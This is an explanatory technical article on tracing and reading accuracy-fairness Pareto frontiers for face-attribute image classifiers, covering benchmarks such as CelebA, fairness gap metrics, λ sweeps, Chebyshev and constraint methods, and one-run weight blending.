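# Accuracy–fairness Pareto frontiers for image classifiers: how they are traced and how to read them

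## What does an accuracy–fairness frontier show?

An accuracy–fairness frontier is a curve that plots the accuracy of classifiers against how unequally they treat groups of people. It leaves out any classifier that another outperforms on one measure without doing worse on the other. In work on images, the classifier usually predicts an attribute of a face, such as smiling or wavy hair, called the target attribute, Y. A second label, the sensitive attribute S, sorts the same photographs into the groups that researchers compare, most often men and women or younger and older people, based on how they appear in the picture.

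Accuracy and fairness often conflict. A network trained only for accuracy may detect smiles more reliably in women's faces than in men's, and training that narrows this difference tends to reduce accuracy. Whoever has to pick a classifier then wants to see the full range of options, with the accuracy and fairness of each. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, proposed giving a regulator, for example, a set of networks ranging from accurate but unfair to fair but inaccurate, and letting the regulator choose.

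### The task and its benchmarks

An attribute classifier takes an image of a face and outputs a score between 0 and 1. A score above some threshold, commonly 0.5, counts as a positive prediction, such as "smiling". Developers train the classifier on labeled photographs and evaluate it on a separate test set. To measure fairness, they also need the sensitive attribute of every test image.

Most published curves for faces come from CelebA. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, built it from photographs of about ten thousand celebrities, with about twenty images of each, and had a professional labelling company mark forty yes-or-no attributes on every image. They split the images by person, so nobody appears in both the training and test sets. The full set holds 202,599 images, according to Park and He (2026) in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*.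 *DBFed* (2023) lists 162,770 for training and 19,962 for testing, which leaves 19,867 for validation, the set developers use to compare settings.

Some of the forty attributes describe the shape of a face (high cheekbones, big nose), some describe make-up or grey hair, and one, "Attractive", records only the annotators' taste. "Male" and "Young" usually serve as the sensitive attributes, although they record how an annotator classified the picture and may not match how the person identifies. The attributes also differ in difficulty. The 2014 network of Liu and colleagues averaged 87% accuracy over all forty, with 92% on smiling and 80% on wavy hair. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared fairness methods and reported best results of 93.1% on smiling and 87.8% on wavy hair.

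UTKFace is about a tenth of the size. According to AICIP, the group that distributes it, it holds over 20,000 faces aged 0 to 116, each labelled with an age, one of two gender codes and one of five race codes. An algorithm estimated these labels and a human annotator checked them. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built FairFace because the older collections consist mostly of White faces. They gathered 108,501 images, mostly from Flickr, and balanced them over seven race groups. Three crowd workers judged the race, gender and age group of each face, and a label was kept if at least two agreed. CelebA has no race labels, so it cannot support a comparison by race.

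The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) lists all three among the datasets that researchers often use to study gender bias. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 500 articles on fair machine learning up to mid-2021 and found nine datasets with ten or more uses. CelebA, with 16, was the only image dataset among them.

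The same label can be the prediction target in one experiment and define the groups being compared in another. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) predict wavy hair on CelebA and compare men with women. On UTKFace, they predict gender and compare race groups. Tang and colleagues also predict gender on UTKFace, but compare people under 35 with everyone else.

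### Accuracy and three fairness gaps

All the usual measures can be computed from one table of counts. The table below gives illustrative counts for a smile classifier tested on images of 600 women and 400 men. Each row is one cell, the set of images that share a target label and a sensitive group.

| Cell (illustrative) | Predicted smiling | Predicted not smiling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, smiling | 270 | 30 | 300 |
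| Women, not smiling | 36 | 264 | 300 |
| Men, smiling | 128 | 32 | 160 |
| Men, not smiling | 12 | 228 | 240 |

**Accuracy** is the share of correct predictions: (270 + 264 + 128 + 228) / 1000 = 89%.

**Balanced accuracy** is the mean of the true positive rate (the share of smiling people classified as smiling) and the true negative rate (the share of unsmiling people classified as unsmiling). Over both groups together, these rates are 398/460 = 86.5% and 492/540 = 91.1%, so balanced accuracy is 88.8%. This is close to the ordinary accuracy because smiling and unsmiling faces are about equally common. The two measures differ more when one class is much more common than the other. On CelebA's "big nose" attribute, Tang and colleagues' network with no fairness treatment reached 81.2% accuracy but only 67.9% balanced accuracy.

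Ŷ is the prediction, and Ŷ = 1 means smiling. S is 0 for women and 1 for men. The vertical bar inside P( ) means "given".

The **demographic parity gap** is | P(Ŷ=1 | S=0) − P(Ŷ=1 | S=1) |. The classifier predicts a smile for 306 of 600 women (51%) and 140 of 400 men (35%), a gap of 16 percentage points. This calculation doesn't use the true labels.

The **equal opportunity gap** is the absolute difference in true positive rates between the two groups, | P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, S=0) − P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, S=1) |. The true positive rate is 270/300 = 90% for women and 128/160 = 80% for men, so the gap is 10 points.

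The **equalized odds gap** is the average of the difference in true positive rates and the difference in false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling people whom the classifier marks as smiling, here 36/300 = 12% for women and 12/240 = 5% for men. The true positive rates differ by 10 points and the false positive rates by 7, so the gap is (10 + 7) / 2 = 8.5 points. Tang and colleagues average the two differences in this way, but *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) adds them, which would give 17 points for the same classifier.

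The measures are not interchangeable. The classifier correctly labels exactly 89% of the women (534 of 600) and 89% of the men (356 of 400). Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, therefore equals its overall accuracy. Comparing accuracies alone would show no disparity, but all three gaps are above zero. A perfect classifier would still have a demographic parity gap of 10 points, because 50% of the women in this test set smile and only 40% of the men do. This difference in the share of positive labels is the base-rate gap. The perfect classifier's other two gaps would be zero.

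### Dominance and the frontier

Each classifier can be plotted as a pair of numbers, its accuracy and its gap on a chosen fairness measure. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) gives the standard rule for comparing these pairs. One model dominates another if it is more accurate and its gap is no larger, or if its gap is smaller and it is at least as accurate. The Pareto frontier is the set of pairs that no available model dominates.

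Take six models, all of them invented. B is the classifier from the table of counts, and F answers "not smiling" to every photograph.

| Model (illustrative) | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 18 points | on the frontier |
| B | 89% | 16 points | out: C dominates it |
| C | 90% | 12 points | on the frontier |
| D | 87% | 6 points | on the frontier |
| E | 85% | 6 points | out: D dominates it |
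| F | 54% | 0 points | on the frontier |

B is not on the frontier because C is both more accurate and fairer. No model beats E on both counts, but D has the same gap and classifies two more faces in a hundred correctly. Wei and Niethammer call a point like E weakly Pareto optimal, and it is not on the frontier either. The rule does not rank A, C, D and F against each other, since each gives up accuracy for a smaller gap. In the plot, capital letters mark the models on the frontier and lowercase letters mark those that dropped out.

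```
gap
 18 |                                         A
 16 |                                       b
 14 |
 12 |                                        C
 10 |
  8 |
  6 |                                   e D
  4 |
  2 |
  0 |    F
    +------------------------------------------
     50        60        70        80        90
                    accuracy (%)
```

Papers usually join the surviving points with a line, although nobody trained a model between D and F. Tossing a coin for each photograph, and using D on heads and F on tails, gives an expected accuracy of 70.5% and an expected gap of 3 points, which is halfway along the straight line between them. For this gap, the straight segment is therefore achievable in principle by choosing between the two models at random, but a smooth curve that bulges beyond it towards better values is a guess.

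Which direction on the plot is better depends on what the axes measure. Four sensible ways of plotting the same two facts about Model D put it in four different places.

| Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Model D (illustrative) | Good corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Gap | (87, 6) | lower right |
| Error | Gap | (13, 6) | lower left |
| Accuracy | 100 − gap | (87, 94) | upper right |
| Error | 100 − gap | (13, 94) | upper left |

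Sakata and Fukuchi use the first layout, as do Tang and colleagues. Wei and Niethammer minimise both quantities, which puts the good corner at the lower left. They measure error with cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for being unsure of a right answer as well as for giving a wrong one, so subtracting their values from 100 does not give an accuracy. It helps to orient two published curves the same way before comparing their shapes.

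### What a plotted curve belongs to

Suppose someone trains a seventh model, G, with 91% accuracy and a gap of 10 points (again, invented figures). It dominates A and C, so the frontier shrinks to G, D and F. The frontier has changed only because someone trained another model. A plotted frontier reflects only the models that were trained, as measured on one test set. In practice, these are often versions of one network, each trained with a different value of a trade-off parameter, λ, that sets how heavily unfairness is penalized.

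The curve also applies to only one target and one sensitive attribute. Tang and colleagues used the same pretrained network and the same CelebA photographs for both smiling and wavy hair. Without any fairness treatment, the demographic parity gap between men and women was 16.4 points for smiling and 37.8 points for wavy hair. The curve for wavy hair therefore starts at a much larger gap, and its shape can't be used to predict the curve for smiling.

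The choice of fairness metric matters as much, and it can even change which model dominates. On UTKFace, with gender as the target and age as the sensitive attribute, the untreated network had a gap of 19.5 points by demographic parity and 1.3 by equal opportunity. On CelebA, with smiling as the target, FairNVT, which adds noise to the part of the network that encodes gender, and FairViT, which masks parts of the network's attention, both reached 93.1% accuracy. FairNVT dominates by demographic parity, with a gap of 9.1 points against 15.7, while FairViT dominates by equalized odds, with 1.9 against 2.5. However, the equalized odds difference is well within the variation across the three training runs behind each figure.

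A traced frontier is different from the best frontier that any model could reach, which Sakata and Fukuchi also define, as the Pareto front over every possible function from an image and a group label to a prediction. That best frontier depends only on the population and the choice of measures, and nobody can determine it from a set of trained networks. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) similarly point out that, for simple linear models, computing the frontier exactly would take full knowledge of the population, and a model fitted to limited data falls short of its target point. A traced curve is therefore much stronger evidence that the balances on it are possible than that better ones are impossible.

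### The empty end of the curve

Model F is on the frontier even though it ignores the image and predicts "not smiling" for everyone. It is correct for the 540 people in the test set who are not smiling, so its accuracy is 54%. Its rates of positive predictions, true positives and false positives are zero for both women and men, so all three gaps are zero. No model can have a smaller gap, so only a more accurate model with a gap of exactly zero could remove F from the frontier.

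When a curve reaches a fairness gap of zero, the classifier at that point may have stopped doing the task and be giving constant or random predictions. Tan and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies demographic parity, and Zietlow and colleagues that constant and random classifiers satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds perfectly. Wei and Niethammer observe that a purely random classifier is perfectly fair by almost every measure of fairness.

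Readers can compare accuracy at the fair end of the curve with that of the best constant answer, which equals the share of the more common label. In a hypothetical dataset where 5% of faces wear a hat, answering "no hat" for every face would score 95% accuracy with no fairness gap, which would put it in the high-accuracy, low-gap corner of the plot. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because it averages the accuracy on each label. A constant answer scores 100% on one label and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is always 50%.

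### The other Pareto frontier

"Pareto" has a second meaning in this literature, and researchers do not always specify which one they intend. Zietlow and colleagues explain in a footnote that some researchers trade overall accuracy against a fairness measure, as above, while others trade the accuracy of one group against that of another. The second kind of plot has no fairness axis. It might show accuracy for women on one axis and accuracy for men on the other, with equal treatment, in the sense of equal accuracy, along the diagonal.

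*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) uses this second frontier. A classifier is on it if no other classifier is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. The paper calls this property "no unnecessary harm". From the classifiers on the frontier, it selects the one with the lowest error for its worst-off group. Tan and colleagues also plot models by their accuracy on two groups. They define an ideal point by the best accuracy any candidate achieved for each group, and use the model nearest that point as their baseline.

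The two frontiers can give different results for the same pair of models. Suppose model P classifies 92% of women and 84% of men correctly, while model Q classifies 83% of women and 82% of men correctly (invented figures, with 600 women and 400 men as before). P has an overall accuracy of 88.8% and a gap of 8 points between the groups' accuracies, while Q has an overall accuracy of 82.6% and a gap of 1 point. Neither model dominates the other on these two measures, so both could appear on a published accuracy–fairness frontier. When women's accuracy is plotted against men's, P dominates Q because it is more accurate for both groups.

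Fallah and colleagues combine the two ideas, which can mislead a reader who looks only at the axes. They plot one group's error against the other's, but they use a rule from earlier work by Liang and colleagues that also compares the difference between the two errors. Under this rule, one model dominates another only if it is at least as good on both groups' errors and on that difference. P therefore does not dominate Q, because Q's errors are closer to equal.

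## How does varying one parameter trace the curve?

Wei and Niethammer observe that almost every method that tackles unfairness during training minimises an error term plus an unfairness term multiplied by the trade-off parameter λ. Retraining with a larger λ usually gives a fairer but less accurate model. Plotting enough of these models produces the curve.

### The penalised loss

For a smile classifier and the demographic parity gap, the simplest version of the loss is

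loss = cross-entropy + λ × | mean score of women − mean score of men |

λ multiplies the fairness penalty, so with λ = 0 the network trains for accuracy alone. When λ is positive and women have the higher mean score, the penalty pulls every woman's score down and every man's up, whether or not the person is smiling. Cross-entropy pulls each score towards its label. Training settles roughly where these pulls balance, and a larger λ shifts the balance towards equal means and more wrong answers. For the equal opportunity gap, the penalty compares mean scores over smiling faces only. For equalized odds, it also compares them over unsmiling faces.

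The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the network, the target, the sensitive attribute and the penalty, and choose a grid of λ values that includes 0.
2. Train a separate network for each λ, preferably several times with different random seeds.
3. Run each network on images held out from training, threshold the scores, and record the accuracy and the chosen gap.
4. Drop every model that another one dominates, and plot the rest. (Choosing the survivors on the test images themselves flatters the curve.)

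*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, did this on a large scale, with 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets. These included UTKFace and three CelebA targets (attractive, wavy hair and smiling), with the images shrunk to 48 by 48 pixels. The experiments took 14,428 GPU hours, or about 19 minutes per run. Full-size photographs and larger networks need far more compute, which is one reason to want a single network that covers every λ.

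In most of their sweeps, a larger λ gave a smaller gap. The exception was adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to predict the sensitive attribute from the classifier's predictions and trains the classifier to make that harder. Its results were scattered, with no consistent trade-off. For the other methods too, fairness varied much more between runs than accuracy did. Even with no penalty, the gap between men and women on "smiling" had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over ten runs. Two neighbouring values of λ can therefore easily come out in the wrong order if each gets only one run.

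### Soft and thresholded gaps

The penalty uses scores because gradient descent can't minimize the thresholded gap. Gradient descent adjusts each weight in the network according to how a slight change in that weight would change the loss. A slight change might move a face's score from 0.620 to 0.621, which is still "smiling", so the counts behind the gap stay the same and the gradient is zero. The gap changes only when a score crosses the threshold, and then it jumps. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual remedy, which is to replace the yes-or-no step with a smooth function. Using the score itself gives the soft gap, the difference between the groups' mean scores.

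The two gaps can disagree badly in either direction:

| Scores (illustrative) | Soft gap | Gap after thresholding at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Women all at 0.6; men half at 0.9 and half at 0.3 | 0 points | 50 points |
| Women all at 0.9; men all at 0.6 | 30 points | 0 points |

In the first row, both groups average 0.6, so the penalty is zero and does not change the classifier, even though it labels every woman as smiling and only half of the men. In the second row, the penalty still reduces accuracy although the predictions are already equal across the groups.

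Other stand-ins can do worse, such as the linear one described in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020), which uses the classifier's raw output before it is converted to a score between 0 and 1. Suppose ten women all have a raw output of +1, nine men have −1 and a tenth man has +19, with positive values meaning "smiling". Both groups average +1 because the tenth man's output offsets the other nine, so the linear penalty is zero even though the thresholded gap is 90 points. Applying a sigmoid (the S-shaped function that turns raw outputs into scores) first limits the tenth man's value to at most 1. The soft gap is then 39 points, which is still too low but not zero.

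Yao and colleagues call the difference between the real gap and its stand-in the surrogate-fairness gap. They found that it tends to be larger for unbounded functions like the linear one, and propose a generalised sigmoid that follows the threshold more closely. But a steeper sigmoid is nearly flat away from the threshold, so it gives little gradient there.

In *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, Liu and Vicente (2020) used COMPAS records to predict which American defendants would reoffend within two years. Their most accurate model wrongly flagged 35% of black defendants who did not reoffend and 17.5% of white ones. At the fair end of the curve, the covariance they used as a stand-in for unfairness was zero, yet the rates were still 28% and 23%. Liu and Vicente suspect that the limited number of samples made the covariance a poor approximation. But even within one fixed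 set of people, a covariance of zero doesn't imply equal error rates.

Readers should also check which gap is on the axis, because some papers plot a soft gap, computed from scores rather than thresholded predictions. Wei and Niethammer do this for all their fairness axes. Han and colleagues report the thresholded demographic parity gap alongside the area between the two groups' cumulative score curves. That area can reveal differences between the groups even when their mean scores are equal (it is 30 points in the first row of the table). When predicting "attractive", with men and women as the groups, their network without a fairness intervention had a thresholded gap of 52.4 points and an area of 37.7. The soft gap, which is the difference in mean scores, can never exceed that area, so plotting it would make this network look at least 14 points fairer.

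### What a weighted sum can select

Even with a perfect penalty and perfect training, varying λ can't produce some undominated models. In an invented example, models A, B and C have error and gap fractions of (0.10, 0.30), (0.13, 0.22) and (0.16, 0.05). None dominates another. The table gives error + λ × gap for each model, and training selects the one with the lowest total.

| λ (illustrative) | A | B | C | Selected |
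|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.130 | 0.160 | A |
| 0.10 | 0.130 | 0.152 | 0.165 | A |
| 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.174 | 0.170 | A |
| 0.24 | 0.172 | 0.183 | 0.172 | A and C tie |
| 0.30 | 0.190 | 0.196 | 0.175 | C |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.185 | C |

No value of λ gives B the lowest total, so a finer grid would not find it. B's total is lower than A's only if 0.13 + 0.22λ < 0.10 + 0.30λ, which requires λ > 0.375, and lower than C's only if 0.13 + 0.22λ < 0.16 + 0.05λ, which requires λ < 0.176.

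Points with the same total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on λ. Minimising the total means sliding that line towards the good corner until it touches the last available model. B sits in a dent, behind the straight line from A to C, so for every λ at least one of A and C has a lower total than B. Optimisation researchers call the weighted sum linear scalarisation, and it finds only points on the convex hull of the frontier, the part that a taut string around the good side would touch.

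Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give an extreme example in *Position*. They minimise cos x while trying to keep sin x small, for x between 0 and 90 degrees. The trade-offs form a quarter circle that bulges away from the corner where both values are lowest, and every point on it is undominated. Yet every weight below 1 selects one end of the curve and every weight above 1 selects the other, so a sweep over a thousand weights would find only those two points.

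It is hard to tell from a sweep whether real face classifiers have dents like this, because training is far from perfect. In theory, minimising a weighted sum with a positive λ never selects a dominated model, since the model that dominates it would have a lower total. But sweeps return many dominated models, because the optimiser stops short of the minimum and because the loss contains cross-entropy and a soft gap, while the plot shows accuracy and, usually, a thresholded gap. Kamani, Forsati and colleagues (2021) warn in *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning* that reducing the two goals to a single objective can leave training anywhere in the dominated region. Imperfect training might also land on B by chance.

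### Chebyshev weights

Wei and Niethammer replace the sum with a maximum. Chebyshev scalarisation multiplies each quantity's distance from its best possible value by a weight, and minimises whichever product is larger. Taking zero as the best value for both, with a weight of 0.22 on error and 0.13 on the gap, the three models score as follows:

| Model (illustrative) | 0.22 × error | 0.13 × gap | Larger of the two |
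|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0220 | 0.0390 | 0.0390 |
| B | 0.0286 | 0.0286 | **0.0286** |
| C | 0.0352 | 0.0065 | 0.0352 |

B has the lowest score. The weights are B's own error and gap swapped, 0.22 on error and 0.13 on gap, so both of its products equal 0.0286. Another model could score lower only if its error were under 0.13 and its gap under 0.22, and it would then dominate B. Weights chosen this way can find any undominated model with a positive error and gap, even one in a dent in the frontier.

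A weakness of the rule is that a model can tie with one that dominates it. A model with an error of 0.13 and a gap of 0.20 would dominate B, but its larger product is also 0.0286, so the two tie. The method therefore guarantees only weakly Pareto optimal solutions.

Wei and Niethammer tested the idea on tabular personal data rather than images. They used the COMPAS records, with race as the sensitive attribute, and census records for predicting income, once with race as the sensitive attribute and once with gender. They first trained at the two extremes to find the range of each term, then rescaled both terms to run from about 0 to 1. They used 15 values of λ and 100 random splits into training and test data, for 1,500 networks per dataset. Their penalty compared the groups' average activations inside the network, giving most weight to people whose other characteristics were typical of both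 groups. For comparison, they trained 1,500 networks adversarially.

| Undominated models out of 1,500 | Chebyshev, penalty on one layer | Chebyshev, penalty on all layers | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by gender | 44 | 27 | 13 |
| Income, by race | 33 | 27 | 9 |
| Reoffending, by race | 89 | 53 | 27 |

These counts are weak evidence that Chebyshev weighting itself helps. The rival method used a different penalty, and the comparison doesn't include a weighted sum with the same penalty. The counts also use the fairness measure that the Chebyshev networks were trained on. The adversarial classifiers had much less training, with about 230 updates on the income data against nearly 8,000. More nondominated points need not mean a better curve, because a single excellent model can dominate all 44. Wei and Niethammer also report that the Chebyshev method often produced dominated points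 and that many different weights led to nearly identical networks.

### Mixing two classifiers

Choosing between two models at random, as in the earlier coin-toss example, is a way to fill the dent that takes less computation. Using A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4 gives an expected error of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.124 and an expected gap of 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20, both lower than B's.

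Zhong and Tandon (2023), in *Learning Fair Classifiers via Min-Max F-divergence Regularization*, prove that randomly mixing a set of classifiers can achieve any weighted average of their accuracy–gap pairs. This works because each group's rate of positive predictions in the mixture is the weighted average of its rates under the separate classifiers. If one classifier favours women and another favours men, their gaps partly cancel, and the mixture's gap is smaller than the average of theirs. Zhong and Tandon swept λ on four real datasets, including CelebA, and evaluated each method by the convex hull of its points.

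A dent therefore matters only to someone who won't randomise between classifiers, but there are good reasons not to. The same photograph submitted twice could get two different answers, and it would be awkward to explain to the person in it that the answer depended on chance. B is still useful to a developer who needs one fixed classifier.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

We can also reach B by choosing the most accurate model whose gap is no larger than a limit ε. With ε = 0.25, A is ruled out and B has a lower error than C. Any limit from 0.22 to just under 0.30 selects B. A limit of 0.30 or more selects A, one from 0.05 to just under 0.22 selects C, and below 0.05 no model qualifies. Sweeping ε therefore also traces the frontier, including its dents.

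A limit also has a plain meaning, unlike a weight. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a developer who must meet a fixed requirement should state it as a limit, because lowering λ relaxes the requirement as surely as loosening the limit would, but can pass for routine tuning. They accept that a penalty may suit a softer preference better, which is closer to the situation of someone tracing a whole curve to see the options.

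Neural networks can approximate a limit by letting λ change during training. After each step, the algorithm raises λ if the gap exceeds ε and lowers it, though never below zero, if there is room to spare:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (gap − ε))

Ramirez and colleagues tried this on a small classification task that required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, gave an average of 70%. The 14 smallest left it between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. With the adjustable weight, 15 of 20 step sizes reached 70%. Accuracy was 84%, against 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer grid might well have included a suitable weight, but each extra weight requires another training run, and adjusting λ added only about 5% to the running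 time.

The version with an adjustable λ still minimises a weighted sum at any given moment, and on the quarter circle the plain update never settles. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the changes in λ before it found the right points. The limit applies only to the stand-in for the gap, measured on the training data, so the thresholded gap on new images can exceed it. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) compares the limits imposed in training with the disparities the models reached. For tight limits, the two were much closer after the stand-in functions were rescaled. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues conclude that there is still no widely accepted standard method for training deep networks under constraints.

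### Following both gradients

Liu and Vicente do not choose λ or ε in advance. If a model is not yet on the frontier, a small change to its weights can normally lower both the error term and the fairness penalty. Their algorithm finds this change by taking a weighted average of the two gradients, recalculating the averaging weights at each step. It starts from five random models and runs a few steps from each, several times. Runs from the same model end in different places because each step uses a random batch of data. The algorithm then deletes the dominated models, removes some models where they are crowded together, and repeats the process until it has 1,500 models or reaches a cap on the number of steps.

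They compared this with a sweep of evenly spaced limits, using a simple linear classifier (logistic regression) and a covariance penalty. Between 70% and 80% of the sweep's models were dominated, although the problem was convex and each limit should in principle have given a good model. After removing the dominated models, they scored the two methods on 40 training sets, half synthetic and half drawn from census income data. The limit sweep's points were slightly better individually, but the gradient method spread its points more evenly and needed less computing time per point.

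That model had a few dozen weights, so keeping 1,500 copies of it takes almost no memory. Keeping and repeatedly updating 1,500 image networks takes far more memory and compute, which probably helps explain why the λ sweep remains common.

### Why λ = 1 has no fixed meaning

Comparing two methods at the same λ is misleading because the useful range of λ depends on the penalty. Han and colleagues tried 14 values from 0.2 to 4 for the difference in mean scores, and 15 values from 50 to 1,000 for HSIC, a penalty based on a general measure of statistical dependence. A λ of 1 is therefore a moderate setting for the first penalty but only a fiftieth of the weakest setting they tried for HSIC.

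Even small changes to the penalty formula change the effect of a given λ. If the penalty is the gap itself, narrowing the gap by 0.01 always lowers the loss by λ/100. If the penalty is the square of the gap, as in Liu and Vicente's covariance version, the same narrowing lowers the loss by less as the gap shrinks. At a gap of 0.10, a small narrowing lowers the loss only as much with a λ of 1 on the squared penalty as with a λ of 0.2 on the plain one. Writing the gap in percentage points rather than as a fraction multiplies the plain penalty by 100.

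Batch size also changes the penalty, because training estimates the gap from a small batch of images. Suppose a very confident classifier predicts a smile for exactly half of the women and half of the men in CelebA. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 7 points in batches of 128, the size Han and colleagues used for faces, and about 2.5 points in batches of 1,024. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that an unfairness penalty estimated from a sample is biased in this way, which suggests that its gradients are biased too. In a *fairret* (2023) experiment on tabular data, the average penalty over batches closely matched the full-data penalty once the batch size reached about 1,024. For very small batches, the average was mostly meaningless, since some batches contained nobody from one of the groups.

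How much small batches damage the curve depends on the penalty. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) introduces FERMI, a penalty designed for small batches. On census income data, FERMI produced nearly the same curve with batches of four as with the full dataset. At a batch size of one, the rival penalties did no better than a naive baseline.

Finally, the same λ has different effects on different targets. The untreated gap between men and women is more than twice as large for wavy hair as for smiling, so two otherwise identical penalties start from very different values, and the accuracy lost for each point of gap removed will differ too. Ramirez and colleagues write that "a coefficient has no meaning on its own". Comparing models by the accuracy and gap they reach avoids the problem.

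### Holes in the curve

Evenly spaced values of λ rarely give evenly spaced points on the curve. On a smooth curve, λ is the exchange rate between accuracy and the gap at the selected point. At λ = 0.2, for example, the last one-point reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by 0.2 points. A wide range of λ values selects almost the same model where the curve bends sharply, while a tiny change in λ moves the selected point a long way where the curve is nearly straight.

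Suppose the error in percent is 9 + 30/gap, for gaps between 5 and 30 points. Setting the magnitude of the slope equal to λ gives a gap of √(30/λ).

| Six values of λ (illustrative) | Resulting gaps, in points |
|---|---|
| Equal steps: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 12, 9, 7, 6, 5.5, 5 |
| Equal ratios: 0.033, 0.068, 0.14, 0.29, 0.59, 1.2 | 30, 21, 15, 10, 7, 5 |

The even grid puts all six models at the fair end and leaves none between 12 and 30 points, so connecting them to the unpenalised model would mean guessing most of the curve. Wei and Niethammer saw the same clumping and spaced their values roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. This helps when the useful values of λ span several orders of magnitude, but nobody knows the right spacing before seeing the curve.

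A practical fix is to train a few models first, find the widest hole and try a λ between the values on either side of it. This can take many runs. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, it took seven to reach one target, a network with half its weights removed. The search can also fail, as it would for A, B and C, where it would close in on λ = 0.24 and keep returning A or C. When two almost equal values of λ still give models on opposite sides of a hole, setting a limit on the gap or using a Chebyshev weight is a better choice for the next training run.

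## Can one trained model supply the whole curve?

A λ sweep requires at least one full training run per point. In Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, a small network for predicting "smiling" on CelebA took about 80 minutes to train. Training forty, the usual number per experiment in that paper, would take one graphics card more than two days. The developer would then have to store forty networks and would still have none for the λ values in between. If the fairness requirement changed after release, the developer might have to train another network.

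Researchers have tried to get the whole curve from one training run by blending two sets of weights, by giving λ to the network as an input, and by moving the decision thresholds after training.

### Blending two sets of weights

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, give one network two complete sets of weights, ω₁ for the accurate end of the curve and ω₂ for the fair end. A mixing value α between 0 and 1 picks a point on the straight line between them. Each training step works as follows:

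1. Draw α at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.
2. Form the mixed weights (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂ and run a batch of images through the network with them.
3. Compute the loss: cross-entropy + α × soft gap + β × (squared cosine of the angle between ω₁ and ω₂).
4. Compute the gradient of the first two terms once, at the mixed weights. Pass a share of 1 − α to ω₁ and a share of α to ω₂.

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in ω₁ and 0.90 in ω₂, and the draw is α = 0.3 (invented figures). The network processes the batch with that weight set to 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.62, and the loss multiplies the fairness gap by 0.3. The correction then goes 70% to ω₁ and 30% to ω₂. Because α sets the position on the line and also serves as λ in the penalised loss, each position has its own balance of accuracy and fairness.

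The last term of the loss keeps the two sets of weights different, because if they were identical, changing α would do nothing. It uses the squared cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same or opposite directions and 0 when they are at right angles.

After training, the developer chooses α, mixes the two sets of weights once and has an ordinary network of the original size. Only someone who wants to keep adjusting the balance needs to store both sets. Han and colleagues recommend handing over only the blended weights where fairness rules apply, because anyone with both sets could also run the model at its least fair setting.

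Blending the weights of an accurate network and a fair one works only if the blends were included in training. Training the two networks separately and blending them afterwards would be simpler, but when Han and colleagues tried it, the error rate was high halfway between the two. A toy network with two weights, a and b, and an output of a × b × input shows how this can happen. The weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both multiply the input by 6, but the point halfway between them is (0, 0), which outputs zero for every input. The coin toss between two classifiers in the earlier examples avoids this problem because it mixes their predictions, not their weights.

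Under that practice, a draw of exactly 0 or 1 almost never happens, so ω₁ almost never trains for accuracy alone. If each batch is weighted by the share of its correction that ω₁ or ω₂ receives, the average penalty weight is 1/3 for ω₁ and 2/3 for ω₂. A flexible enough network could still reach the right model at each end, but both ends are worth checking against separately trained networks.

### What it costs and how it did on CelebA

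The second set of weights doubles the memory used for weights during training. Training time grows by much less, because the slow step, calculating gradients, still happens once per batch. On four tabular datasets, it rose by 20% to 55%, with an average of 36%. On ACS-E, census data for predicting employment, an ordinary model took 3.53 seconds to train and the new one took 4.25. The paper's abstract appears to swap these figures, giving 3.53 seconds for the new method and 425 seconds for 100 ordinary models. With the figures corrected, 100 ordinary models take 353 seconds, so the speedup is about 83-fold, not 120-fold.

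For CelebA, they used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. It predicted the label "attractive", and the groups were men and women in one experiment and younger and older people in the other. For comparison, they trained 20 separate networks in each experiment, one for each λ from 0.05 to 1.00 in steps of 0.05, and one network for accuracy alone.

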